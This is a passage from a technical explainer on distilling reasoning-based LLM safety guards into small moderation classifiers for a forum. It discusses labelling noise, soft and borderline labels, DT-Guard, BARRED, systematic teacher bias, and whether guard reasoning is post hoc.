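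The teacher then labels every post under one version of the policy. If a moderator rewords a rule halfway through, the classifier will learn different policies from the two halves of the data, so it makes sense to store the policy text, model version and settings with each verdict. The computing is manageable. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) labelled about 97,000 prompts in 7.9 hours on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Their teacher, Llama Guard 3, gives its verdict without reasoning, so a reasoning guard would take considerably longer on the same card.

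Running the teacher five times on every post would cost five times as much, and most posts don't need it, but it is hard to know which ones do. The teacher's score after one run doesn't help much, because reasoning pushes it close to 0 or 1. The forum could label every post twice and add runs where the two verdicts differ. But if the teacher calls the go-between post a violation in 60% of runs, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so this would miss about half of such posts. Three runs would produce a disagreement on 72% of them, and five runs on 91%.

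Comparing the guard's labels with a second model's can also reveal which labels are uncertain. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, even when both models came from the same family.

Moderators should then check the labels on the posts with split votes and on a random sample of the posts where every run agreed. They should judge each post before seeing the teacher's verdict, which might otherwise sway them.

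The test set has to be kept separate from this labelling process. da Cruz Filho and colleagues scored their teacher on their 6,361 test prompts but never used its verdicts as the correct answers, because that would have measured only agreement with the teacher. They also deleted from the training data any prompt that appeared in the test set. The test set included 600 harmless prompts because the public benchmarks they drew on contained only harmful ones, which cannot be used to measure false alarms. One weakness is that they translated each benchmark's harm categories into their own seven without checking the result against human judgement. A forum can avoid this by having its moderators label the test posts directly.

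### Four ways to record doubt

Suppose the guard runs five times on the go-between post and returns violation, no violation, violation, violation, no violation. The forum can keep a single verdict, normally the first, which is 1 (violation) here but would have been 0 if the second run had come first. It can also take the majority vote, which is 1, or use the vote share, three out of five, as a soft label of 0.6. Or it can create a separate "borderline" class and train the student to choose among three answers.

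For the first three, the loss is the one given earlier for a target q and a student score s. With natural logarithms, the post contributes:

| Target | Loss at s = 0.60 | Loss at s = 0.90 | Score with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict, "violation" (q = 1) | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Single verdict, "no violation" (q = 0) | 0.92 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Majority vote (q = 1) | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1 |
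| Vote share (q = 0.6) | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.6 |

At a score of 0.60, the vote share gives a higher loss than the majority vote, but that doesn't make it a worse target, because its loss is already at its minimum there. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is s − q with respect to the raw score behind s, where q is the target. At 0.60 the slope is zero under the vote share, so the score stays the same, while under the majority vote it is −0.40, so training keeps pushing the score towards 1.

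A student with a borderline class outputs three probabilities, for example 0.30 for no violation, 0.20 for borderline and 0.50 for violation. If the target is borderline, the loss is −log 0.20, or 1.61, and it reaches zero only when the student assigns borderline a probability of 1. The borderline label shows that the teacher's votes were split but not how they split, so a 4–1 vote and a 3–2 vote produce the same target.

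Single verdicts do less damage than the table suggests when the data contains many similar posts. Of 100 near-identical go-between posts, about 60 would be labelled 1 and 40 labelled 0, so the score that minimises total loss is still 0.6. A five-run majority vote would instead label 68% of these posts as violations, and the figure approaches 100% with more runs, so the student becomes more confident than the teacher. This helps if the teacher's verdicts vary only because of noise and the post has a clear right answer, but it hurts if the policy leaves the question open.

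The vote share is noisy too. With five runs, its standard error is about 0.22, so a true share of 0.6 will often appear as 0.4 or 0.8. A forum with plenty of unlabelled posts may do better to use its runs to label more posts rather than collect more votes per post.

Voting is also least reliable on the posts where it is used, those the guard is unsure about. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) measures this on mathematics problems, where the right answer is known. When at least half of a small model's eight attempts agreed, the most common answer was correct 87% of the time across all problems, but only 69% on problems the model was unsure about. Safety verdicts have only two possible answers, so the percentages will differ, but voting will probably still be less reliable on the uncertain posts.

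A vote share measures how inconsistent the teacher is, and the posts it labels inconsistently may be quite different from the ones people disagree about. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of predicting how human annotators split, on five datasets that include hate speech. In one, a model predicted the most likely human label ten times and the researchers counted the answers. In the other, the model stated directly what share of annotators would say yes. In 95% of 120 comparisons, asking for the share directly was better at identifying the items that divided people. Counting was better at predicting the majority label.

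Reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family did worse than comparable conventional models on the items where people split most, winning only 18% of 50 comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a small sample of the reasoning models' outputs and found that they were usually based on the assumption that every annotator would apply the guidelines the same way. This is partly the right behaviour for a guard, whose job is to apply the policy, but it makes five unanimous runs weak evidence that the forum's moderators would agree. If the forum wants a soft label that predicts its moderators' verdicts, it can prompt the teacher to estimate directly how they would split, or collect several human verdicts on the posts in question.

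The best-documented borderline class is the "Controversial" label in Qwen3Guard. The Qwen team first labelled its data by a vote among several Qwen models, which reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. It then split the data in half and varied the mix of examples to train models on each half that leaned towards "unsafe" and others that leaned towards "safe". Each set of models labelled the half it had not been trained on, and content was labelled Controversial where the two leanings disagreed. The operator decides later whether to treat Controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

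With the borderline class added, the F1 of the 4-billion-parameter guard rose from 71.1 to 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode, and from 86.1 to 90.9 on the Aegis benchmark in strict mode. In the other mode, it fell to 66.2 and 75.3. On chatbot responses, the better mode scored between 0.7 points below and 5.4 points above the two-class guard. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the borderline class, because the Qwen team picked the better mode for each benchmark and did not give the two-class guard an adjustable threshold, which might have produced some of the same gain. Still, the class is useful to a platform that expects to change its strictness without new labels.

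### DT-Guard's pipeline and the missing 800,000

*DT-Guard*, from Ant Group, describes a much larger labelling run. The researchers collected 1,918,565 samples from public safety datasets, about half of them prompts and half responses. GLM-5.1, a general-purpose language model, wrote its reasoning for each sample, followed by the user's intent, a risk category and a verdict of Safe, Unsafe or Borderline.

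If the verdict matched the dataset label, the sample went straight into the corpus. If it didn't, GLM-5.1 judged the sample three more times. If those runs disagreed, the sample was labelled Borderline. If all three agreed on changing the dataset's label, the sample went to human experts, who either confirmed the change or had the sample removed. The process retained 1,121,574 samples, or 58.46%. Balancing the classes then reduced these to 811,897, of which 5.5% were Borderline.

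The pipeline's weak spot is the first comparison. If the dataset label for the go-between post is "violation" and GLM-5.1 gives the same label in 60% of runs, then 60% of such posts match on the first run and enter the corpus as plainly unsafe. The other 40% get three more runs, which split with probability 0.72, so only 29% of the posts (0.4 × 0.72) become Borderline. If the dataset label is "harmless", 43% do. This calculation leaves out cases where GLM-5.1 answers Borderline on the first run. The pipeline therefore preserves more ambiguous cases than a simple filter, but it probably gives many of them a firm label.

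The process removed almost 797,000 samples before balancing, and *DT-Guard* gives no breakdown of them. It describes only one removal rule in detail, rejection by an expert, and it seems unlikely that experts rejected hundreds of thousands of samples by hand. If much of the loss came from samples that GLM-5.1 labelled differently from the dataset, the corpus is easier to classify than the traffic it came from.

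Discarding every post on which the teacher's runs disagree, as some builders do to avoid the problem, would be a mistake for go-between posts. Requiring five unanimous runs would remove 91% of them, and 88% of those left would be labelled "violation", compared with 60% of the teacher's original verdicts. The student would train on few examples of the policy's hardest question, and those few would make the answer look clearer than it is.

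Having people label the examples where the model's answers disagree works better than having them label those where it looks uncertain. Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa, a small encoder, on tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, was 75.2 with human labels and 56.5 with labels from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then varied the examples in the Qwen model's prompt and substituted human labels wherever its answer changed, which raised macro-F1 to 74.1. Substituting human labels where the model's probabilities looked uncertain raised it to only 61.4.

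The labelling model was small and dated, and some of the improvement comes from including human labels at all. These students also still varied more between training runs than students trained entirely on human labels. Even so, the result suggests that a forum with limited moderator time should spend much of it on posts where the teacher's verdict changes.

### Writing boundary cases with BARRED

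A forum's traffic may contain only a handful of go-between posts. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) instead generates difficult cases from a written rule and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. The language model GPT-5-mini first lists the dimensions along which cases can vary, then possible values for each. For the forum, one dimension might be the poster's role, with values such as seller, buyer, go-between and reviewer. The software picks a dimension, a value and a target label at random, and the model writes a case that fits all three and lies close to the rule's boundary.

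Next, the case goes through a debate. An "advocate" always argues for the target label. Two judges, one instructed to favour recall and the other precision, give their verdicts and may revise them in a second round after reading the other arguments. The case enters the training set only if both judges accept the target label. Otherwise, the model rewrites the case in light of the objections and the debate starts again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

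Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 training cases for each of four policies and trained students on the labels alone. One policy requires a customer-service agent to send a specific reply when a user repeats a message three times. Another bans disclosing employees' GPS coordinates. The other two cover whether an AI agent's plan follows its instructions and whether a text gives health advice. The table shows percent accuracy on the human-curated test sets.

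| Model | Repetition (158 cases) | Privacy (112) | Plan (164) | Health (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89 | 77 | 87 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini (wrote and judged the data) | 94 | 87 | 92 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 48 | 53 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 92 | 80 | 87 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained | 93 | 85 | 92 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 96 | 87 | 93 | 89 |

The 3-billion-parameter student, the smallest, matched gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on one policy and beat it by 3 or 4 points on the other three. Because the test sets are small, each score has a margin of error of about 5 to 8 points either way, so it is safer to say that the two models performed about equally well. The larger students' leads of 10 and 14 points on health advice are harder to attribute to chance.

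Both researchers work for Plurai, the company behind BARRED, and so have a commercial interest in the result, although they have published the code and test data. The original benchmark had only 34 cases for the repetition policy and 22 for the privacy policy, and the researchers added the rest with human annotation. For the plan policy, a person created the bad plans by introducing faults into 82 good ones. The comparison may also understate how well OpenAI's guard performs, because every model got the same prompt, and the repetition and privacy rules are a sentence each, far shorter than the policies OpenAI recommends.

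The researchers ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time, and the results support checking labels more strongly than they support this particular guard. With the debate, a student reached 85% on a human-curated test. Without any verification it reached 58%, and when a single model critiqued and revised its own cases it reached 53%, which is close to guessing on a balanced test. Evidently, a model that tries to write a case just inside the rule often ends up on the wrong side of it. Accuracy also rose as the researchers added more values per dimension, quickly at first and then more slowly.

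The debate also changes ambiguous cases. In one example for the repetition rule, the user asks whether adding legs to a bet raises the payout, whether it lowers the payout, and whether removing legs lowers it. The target label was "no violation", but one judge thought the user was asking the same question three times. The rewritten case keeps two of the questions and replaces the third with one about cashing out early. This makes the "no violation" label more secure, but it also makes the case much easier.

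The forum's policy doesn't say how to treat go-betweens, so the debate could not establish a correct label for them. The target label is random, and the judges would either accept whichever label their shared model favours or force a rewrite that removes the difficulty. BARRED is therefore best suited to cases that are hard to judge but have a right answer under the policy. The forum has to decide any questions its policy leaves open before using BARRED to label them.

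### Mistakes the teacher makes every time

Voting and debate reduce errors that vary between runs. They do little about a mistake that the teacher makes consistently, such as passing every go-between. Lu and Smith describe the consequence with an approximate decomposition of the student's error:

$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\big]$$

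KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. P is the true distribution of labels for a given text, P_S is the teacher's, and P̂ is the student's, so the first term is the teacher's error and the second is the student's error in copying the teacher. More labels from the same teacher shrink only the second term. In Lu and Smith's experiments, students trained on a model's labels stopped improving earlier than students trained on human labels. Soft labels don't solve this, because a student that matches biased probabilities learns the bias, as *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains.

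Measuring a student's agreement with the teacher can't reveal such a mistake, and can favour a student that copies it. Suppose a test has 1,000 posts, including 40 go-between posts that moderators would remove. The teacher passes all 40 and labels the rest correctly. Student A copies the teacher on every post, while student B differs only by flagging the 40 go-between posts. A scores 100% against the teacher's labels and 96% against the moderators' labels, while B scores 96% and 100%. A forum that chose its student by agreement with the teacher would therefore pick the worse one.

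Yue and Vance found a consistent mistake of this kind in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (October 2026). They had Claude Haiku label 1.25 million news comments that already had crowd labels. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Some of this reflects Haiku's low threshold, since it flagged 22% of all comments and the crowd flagged 7.6%. But when Yue and Vance set seven language models to flag as many comments as the crowd, every model still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none.

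The word "you" was itself part of the cause. When Yue and Vance changed it to "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a discussion, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Repeated runs would not have exposed the problem, because relabelling a sample changed only 2.4% of Haiku's verdicts. A student trained on these labels could easily learn to treat "you" as a sign of harm, which would be misleading on a forum where people mostly talk to each other. The effect did not appear in conversations with chatbots, so it is probably a bigger concern for platforms that moderate posts than for those that screen chatbot traffic.

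Other work also finds uneven errors behind good overall scores. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) analyses a language model that graded chatbot responses for harm. The model disagreed with the human labels on 329 of 5,000 responses, an error rate below 7%. But 233 of these errors were false alarms, more than the 146 cases that humans had labelled harmful, and half of the false alarms concerned violence. The model also had 34 misses on sexual content. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four language models each exceeded 0.95 balanced accuracy on a standard hate-speech test but treated some identity groups differently from others.

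These three studies examined labels, but an older result shows that labelling errors can carry over into the classifier. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that human annotators had labelled tweets in African American English as toxic too often. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to classify such tweets as offensive.

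The evidence is less clear for distilled guards. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that their teacher and students were weak on the same three categories: sensitive information, harmful advice and non-violent crime. The teacher and its 0.5-billion-parameter student both had an F1 of about 0.4 on each category. The students may have inherited the teacher's errors, but the researchers suspect that the category definitions are the cause, and errors in the test labels would produce the same pattern.

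Checking the teacher's labels against data with known answers revealed two blind spots before training. One dataset contained only synthetic personal information, which the teacher often failed to flag. Two others contained only harmful requests, but the teacher marked roughly 240 of them safe. Correcting these labels made no measurable difference to the overall score of the small student tested, which is unsurprising because the correction affected about 2% of the training data.

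A forum can do the same on a small scale by writing posts whose correct label is certain and mixing them into the labelling run. It can also change one word that shouldn't matter, as Yue and Vance did, and see whether the verdict changes. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, recommends breaking errors down by category and separating false alarms from misses. A random sample often contains too few posts in a category for this. If 1 post in 100 involves a go-between, 300 random posts will contain about three. Searching for 50 such posts and having moderators label them works better. If the teacher passes 45 that the moderators would remove, the forum can add a sentence about go-betweens to the policy and run the teacher again before training a student.

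## Training a classifier on labels alone

Once the teacher has labelled the posts, the simplest next step is to train a student on the verdicts without the reasoning. A decoder, an encoder and a small network on frozen embeddings can all learn from the same posts and verdicts. But training changes a different part of each, which affects how much compute training needs and which distinctions the student can learn.

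### A decoder that answers in one token

To train a decoder, the builder adds the correct verdict after each post and penalises the model for giving that verdict a low probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the post with any instructions, y is the verdict and θ denotes the model's parameters. The loss excludes the post's tokens because the forum doesn't need the model to write posts.

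Adjusting every parameter of a large decoder takes a lot of memory, so many builders use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A and B are long, thin matrices. If W₀ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction needs about 66,000. Na trained a Llama decoder with 1.24 billion parameters this way, correcting only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

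Published training sets for decoders are large; Na's has about 127,000 examples. Prem's *MiniGuard-v0.1*, a vendor's report on a 0.6-billion-parameter decoder, gives a macro-F1 of 52.5 before training and 85.0 after training on labels alone. Some of that rise may come from learning the output format, because this guard has to write a short structured answer.

A decoder can receive a question together with the post, so one model can handle several rules. *Shieldstral* turns every label into the answer to a yes/no question, which lets it combine public datasets whose harm categories don't match. But each pass answers only one question, so checking a post against twelve rules takes twelve passes.

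A single-token decoder also can't output an intermediate result. For the go-between post, a reasoning guard can first conclude that the author isn't the seller and then determine whether an introduction counts as selling. A direct-label classifier of any design must compute the verdict from the text in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

### An encoder with several heads

Na's main student is ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters. Its three heads share one representation h of the text, and training minimises the sum of their losses:

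$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} \mathrm{CE}(W_k h,\; y^{(k)})$$

CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that head k gives to the correct label. Na trained for one pass over the corpus in batches of 16, or about 8,000 updates.

Because every token can attend to the whole text, the words "message me" at the end of a post can change how the encoder represents "aimbot" at the beginning. One pass produces a prediction from every head. But the heads are fixed when training ends, so adding a category requires a new head and new labels.

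The encoder also has to fit everything relevant into h. Each head can only draw a flat boundary through the space of these representations, but training can rearrange that space until a flat boundary works.

### A small network on frozen embeddings

With frozen embeddings, the small network can learn a curved boundary, but training can't change the posts' positions in the embedding space.

Tan and colleagues trained LionGuard 2 on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. The labels came from three language models, chosen from six candidates because they agreed best with six human annotators. LionGuard 2 is therefore an example of label distillation, although its teachers were general-purpose models. The network has a head for each of six harm categories and one for an overall safe/unsafe verdict, all trained together with binary cross-entropy. Adding the overall head improved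 F1, but its output contradicts those of the category heads on about 4% of examples.

In a pilot with about 31,000 sentences, Tan and colleagues compared this design with two models they fine-tuned. Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

| Model | Own test set (F1) | Singlish benchmark (F1) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on OpenAI embeddings | 82.9 | 85.8 | 60 seconds on a CPU |
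| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) with LoRA | 82.1 | 89.8 | 16 hours on an A100 |
| Fine-tuned Snowflake embedding model | 74.1 | 67.3 | 3 hours on a T4 |

The large guard's 4-point lead on Singlish may justify sixteen hours of training for a platform whose policy rarely changes, but the small network looks better for one that retrains every week.

The choice of embedding affects performance far more than these figures show. When Tan and colleagues trained the same network on different frozen embeddings, F1 on the Singlish benchmark was 88.1 with OpenAI's embedding, 64.2 with one from Cohere and 44.6 with Snowflake's. A forum should therefore test several embeddings on its own posts before adopting this design.

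The source of the texts mattered as much. The network averaged an F1 of 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments and 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets. Adding those datasets to the local comments raised the average by just 1.2 points. LionGuard 2 had mixed results on general English tests, beating the standard Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails (73.7 to 68.2) but losing to it on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (70.5 to 82.2).

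A separate embedding model is unnecessary if a language model is already processing the text. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) describes a guard for chatbot prompts that takes the chatbot's internal representation from one layer, averages it over all tokens, and feeds it to a network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. This adds very little delay, but the operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It also saves no computation on a forum where people write to each other, because no language model is already processing their messages.

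Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a follow-up to the encoder study, describes a compromise. The guard starts from an embedding model for text and images with 2 billion parameters, adjusts it with LoRA, and compares each representation h with a few learned reference vectors r, two for safe content and four for harmful content:

$$z_c = \log\left(\frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{k=1}^{K_c} \exp\left(\frac{\cos(h, r_k^c)}{\beta}\right)\right), \qquad p = \sigma(z_{\text{harm}} - z_{\text{safe}})$$

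K_c is the number of reference vectors in class c, cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the constant β (0.2 here) controls how much the closest reference dominates. The result p is the probability of harm. With several reference vectors for the harmful class, different kinds of harm, such as fraud and violence, can occupy different regions without separate labels.

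Na trained this guard on the labels of about 123,000 examples from a multimodal version of the GuardReasoner corpus. It averaged an F1 of 77.3 on chatbot responses, compared with 76.6 for a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard trained on the same corpus. It scored lower than the reasoning guard on user prompts, 75.9 compared with 78.7. Most of that gap came from images, since the two guards were a point apart on text prompts.

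### The same model with and without reasoning

Comparisons like that one mix the effect of reasoning with the effects of model, size and training method. In the earlier study, Na tried to isolate the effect of reasoning by training the same Llama decoder on the GuardReasoner corpus in two ways, once to write the reasoning trace and then the verdict, and once to write only the verdict. The data, optimiser and number of passes were the same. Na did the same with T5, an older type of model that encodes the input and then generates an answer, and compared both models with LeanGuard, the label-only encoder.

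The scores are average F1 over three tasks (detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals) and 13 test sets. The last two rows are for the models Liu and colleagues released, which also went through preference training.

| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 decoder | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 encoder-decoder | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
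| LeanGuard encoder | 395 million | – | 82.90 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 1.24 billion | 82.05 | – |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 3 billion | 82.50 | – |

For the Llama decoder, reasoning made no measurable difference. Each figure is the mean of three training runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, so the difference between the two means has a margin of error of up to about 0.9 points. The experiment rules out a gain of several points from reasoning under this training recipe, but not a gain of half a point. GuardReasoner-1B, which was trained for longer, is only 0.63 points ahead of the label-only decoder.

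T5 did much worse when it had to write reasoning. Na suspects exposure bias: the model always continues from a correct trace during training, but in use it continues from its own text, including its mistakes, and a model this small probably makes many. Na treats the T5 result as supporting evidence only.

The encoder's higher score is hard to explain because the two models differ in several ways. The encoder was pretrained more recently and processes text in both directions, and Na trained all its weights but used LoRA on the decoder. Na therefore claims only that a small classifier is sufficient. Changes to the encoder's training also changed its score by more than reasoning changed the decoder's. A longer training schedule gave 83.37, while a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels gave 81.83.

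Na extends the finding to models with 3 billion parameters, but the experiment does not establish this, because Na compared GuardReasoner-3B with the encoder without training a label-only version of the same 3-billion-parameter model.

### Is the verdict fixed before the reasoning?

Na's explanation is that the guard reaches a verdict when it first reads the input, then writes reasoning to justify it. Two measurements support this. When Na resampled the reasoning and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also fitted a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input) to the guard's state at the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the trace. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the trace and at the end.

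The first measurement shows that the reasoning is consistent, but it may still be necessary. Someone who multiplies 48 by 37 on paper five times will usually get 1,776 every time, but most people couldn't give the answer without the working. A more direct test would compare the guard's immediate verdict with its verdict after reasoning. Na's argument depends on the two agreeing, but the study doesn't measure whether they do. Capital One's researchers made this comparison for their guard, and reasoning changed about 40% of the verdicts on policies for which the guard had chosen to reason.

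The probe result is also hard to interpret. Reasoning guards usually give their final verdict a probability close to 0 or 1, so a probe that outputs 0.67 at that point is detecting the verdict only weakly. It may be responding to the subject of the text, which stays the same throughout. If 0.67 is an average over many inputs, increases on some could also cancel decreases on others.

Even if the verdict forms early, this may be because GuardReasoner was trained on reasoning traces that GPT-4o wrote after being given the correct label. A guard that learned to reason through reinforcement learning might behave differently.

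Work on other tasks shows that a model's final answer can be predictable before it reasons, even when the reasoning improves its accuracy. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied probes to five small language models just before they began to reason. When the task was to judge whether statements about sports were plausible, the probe predicted the final answer of Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) with an AUC of 0.956. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reasoning still raised the model's accuracy from 77.8% to 89.0%, and replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed 52% of the answers in a sample of questions the model had answered correctly.

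That was the most extreme case. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The task closest to moderation, judging whether a social interaction is acceptable, fits Na's account well. On this task, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.99, and reasoning changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.6 points. The probes were much weaker on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most of the models a good deal.

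The difficulty of the case also seems to matter. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into the reasoning of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as it judged whether requests for music playlists were safe. The model's internal state soon returned to normal in easy cases but stayed changed for many steps in hard ones. The researchers defined hard cases as those in which flawed reasoning affected the model's answer, which weakens this evidence. But *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found a similar pattern with general questions. Probes could find the answer to easy questions well before the written reasoning revealed it, while on hard questions the answer emerged in both at about the same pace.

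### Are the 5% the ambiguous cases?

The 5% of inputs whose label changed are all ambiguous, because an input is ambiguous by definition if runs of the guard disagree on it. The true share of ambiguous inputs is higher, since a single run can match the majority even on an ambiguous input. If the guard labels the go-between post a violation in 60% of runs, for example, a single run will disagree with the majority of five others only 46% of the time. If every ambiguous input were like this one, about 11% of inputs would have to be ambiguous to produce a change rate of 5.08%.

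Figures for other guards are similar. In the follow-up study, Na compared pairs of runs and found different verdicts on 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. By the same reasoning, this means about 5% of texts and 16% of images are unstable. Sreedhar and colleagues ran a reasoning guard four times on its training examples, and it was right every time on 85% of them. The other 15% include examples it always got wrong, so the unstable share is somewhat lower.

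A useful effect on a group this small may not show up in the overall score. Capital One's researchers found that reasoning raised F1 by 7 to 9 points on hard cases. If 11% of a benchmark improved that much and the rest didn't improve, the overall score would rise by roughly 0.8 to 1 point, which is about the smallest change Na's experiment could detect.

The stable 95% may also contain ambiguous cases. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study, repeated identical requests ten times with nine language models, using items selected for being borderline. The safe/unsafe verdict changed at least once on only 6.4% of WildGuard items and 9.0% of Aegis items. Verdicts were somewhat easier to overturn on items that had split the human annotators. When told falsely that three reviewers disagreed with them, the models changed their verdict on 37.0% of such items in WildGuard and 26.6% of the others. *Two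 Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) similarly found that, in content moderation, human disagreement was almost unrelated to the risk of a decision with bad consequences.

The 5% are therefore probably a small part of what the forum's moderators would find ambiguous. Na doesn't report the two Llama decoders' accuracy on these inputs, which would be the most useful number for deciding whether to keep the reasoning, but suggests in the follow-up that reasoning plausibly helps on prompts whose intent is ambiguous.

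### Random errors and systematic ones

To see how well the students tolerate bad labels, Na changed a share of the training labels at random and trained again:

| Labels changed | LeanGuard (F1) | T5, labels only (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost an average of 0.81 points for each 10% of labels changed, and T5 lost 1.55. (The encoder starts from 83.04 here because the test used a single training run, not the mean of three.) Na takes this as evidence that a heavier reasoning guard isn't more robust, but the experiment didn't test a reasoning guard.

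The encoder's resilience is less surprising than it looks. Let p(x) be the probability that the correct label for text x is "violation", and suppose a share η of all labels is reversed at random. The probability that x has the label "violation" in the training data is then

$$\eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,p(x)$$

As long as η is below one half, the probability of a violation label after reversal is above 0.5 exactly when p(x) is. With 30% of labels reversed, a post that should be labeled a violation with probability 0.95 still gets that label 68% of the time. A student trained on enough data will be less confident but will classify posts the same way at a threshold of 0.5. Reversing labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2η, here 0.4, so for close cases the student needs about 1/0.4², or six times, as many examples to learn the same thing.

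Unlike random errors, a teacher's systematic errors don't average out. Suppose the forum has 20,000 training posts, of which 1,000 are go-between posts that its moderators would remove. If 5% of all labels are wrong at random, about 950 of the go-between posts still have the correct label, and the student learns to flag them. If the teacher instead passes every go-between post and makes no other mistakes, 5% of the labels are again wrong, but the student learns to pass go-between posts because all 1,000 of them are mislabeled.

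Na's result is therefore reassuring about teacher errors that vary from run to run, but it does not apply to errors the teacher makes consistently.

Random errors can also do more damage when violations are rare. In 1,000 unselected forum posts with 10 violations, reversing 10% of labels would leave 9 violations correctly labelled and mislabel about 99 harmless posts as violations. The formula still holds, but the student has very few real violations to learn from. This is another reason to add likely violations to the sample before labelling.

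### How many labels are enough

The encoder reached an F1 of 81.43 with a quarter of the corpus, about 32,000 examples, and using all 127,000 added about 1.5 points. LionGuard 2 needed about as many texts as that quarter, and the BARRED students did well on single narrow rules with only 1,000 examples. For a forum, 20,000 to 30,000 labelled posts therefore seems a reasonable first target.

That estimate may be optimistic for unusual rules. The GuardReasoner corpus covers familiar harms such as violence and fraud, which a pretrained model can already largely recognise. The forum's rule distinguishes selling cheats from discussing them, and both kinds of post share a topic and use much of the same vocabulary.

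Na argues that the encoder also takes less work to retrain when policies change, because a reasoning guard would need new traces for the whole corpus. This is true of a guard like GuardReasoner, which learned one fixed set of labels, but not of a guard that takes the policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Dataset labels, easy benchmarks and the NVIDIA result

LeanGuard learned from dataset labels, so the study has no teacher model. Even with one, the share of the gap kept would mean little here, because GuardReasoner-1B leads the label-only decoder by only 0.63 points, barely more than the variation between training runs.

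The errors that Liu and colleagues found in the test labels make small differences even harder to interpret. On the mislabeled examples, an encoder that repeats errors it learned from the annotators scores higher than a guard that reasons its way to the correct answer.

Na also says that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help much. A single direction in the encoder's internal space separates harmful from harmless content with an AUC of 0.926, so most decisions need little more than a weighted sum of features. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that take several steps to apply or that combine rules, which these benchmarks don't test.

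Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA found that reasoning raised their 8-billion-parameter model's score by an average of 0.9 points across nine safety tests, but the gain came from two of them. Scores rose 6.9 points on OpenAI's moderation set and 5.9 points on responses from XSTest, which checks whether models wrongly treat harmless requests as dangerous. On the other seven tests, scores fell 0.7 points on average. This is roughly what one would expect if reasoning helps when a text sounds more or less harmful than it is, and otherwise does nothing or slightly hurts.

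Model size doesn't explain why Na found no gain. When Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reasoning raised the average by 2.3 points, more than it did at 8 billion. Prem reports a gain of 3.6 points from adding traces to the training data of its 0.6-billion-parameter model, even though that model writes no reasoning when it is used. The NVIDIA averages appear to rest on one trained model per setting, so a difference of 0.9 points could be partly luck. Gains of 6 or 7 points on individual tests are less likely to be luck. A forum whose difficult posts resemble those tests would lose more by dropping the reasoning than either study's average suggests.

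## Training with reasoning and running without it

Prem's result suggests that training on reasoning traces can help a student model even if it never writes them once deployed. If the method worked reliably, a forum could get some of the benefit of reasoning while running as fast as a label-only classifier.

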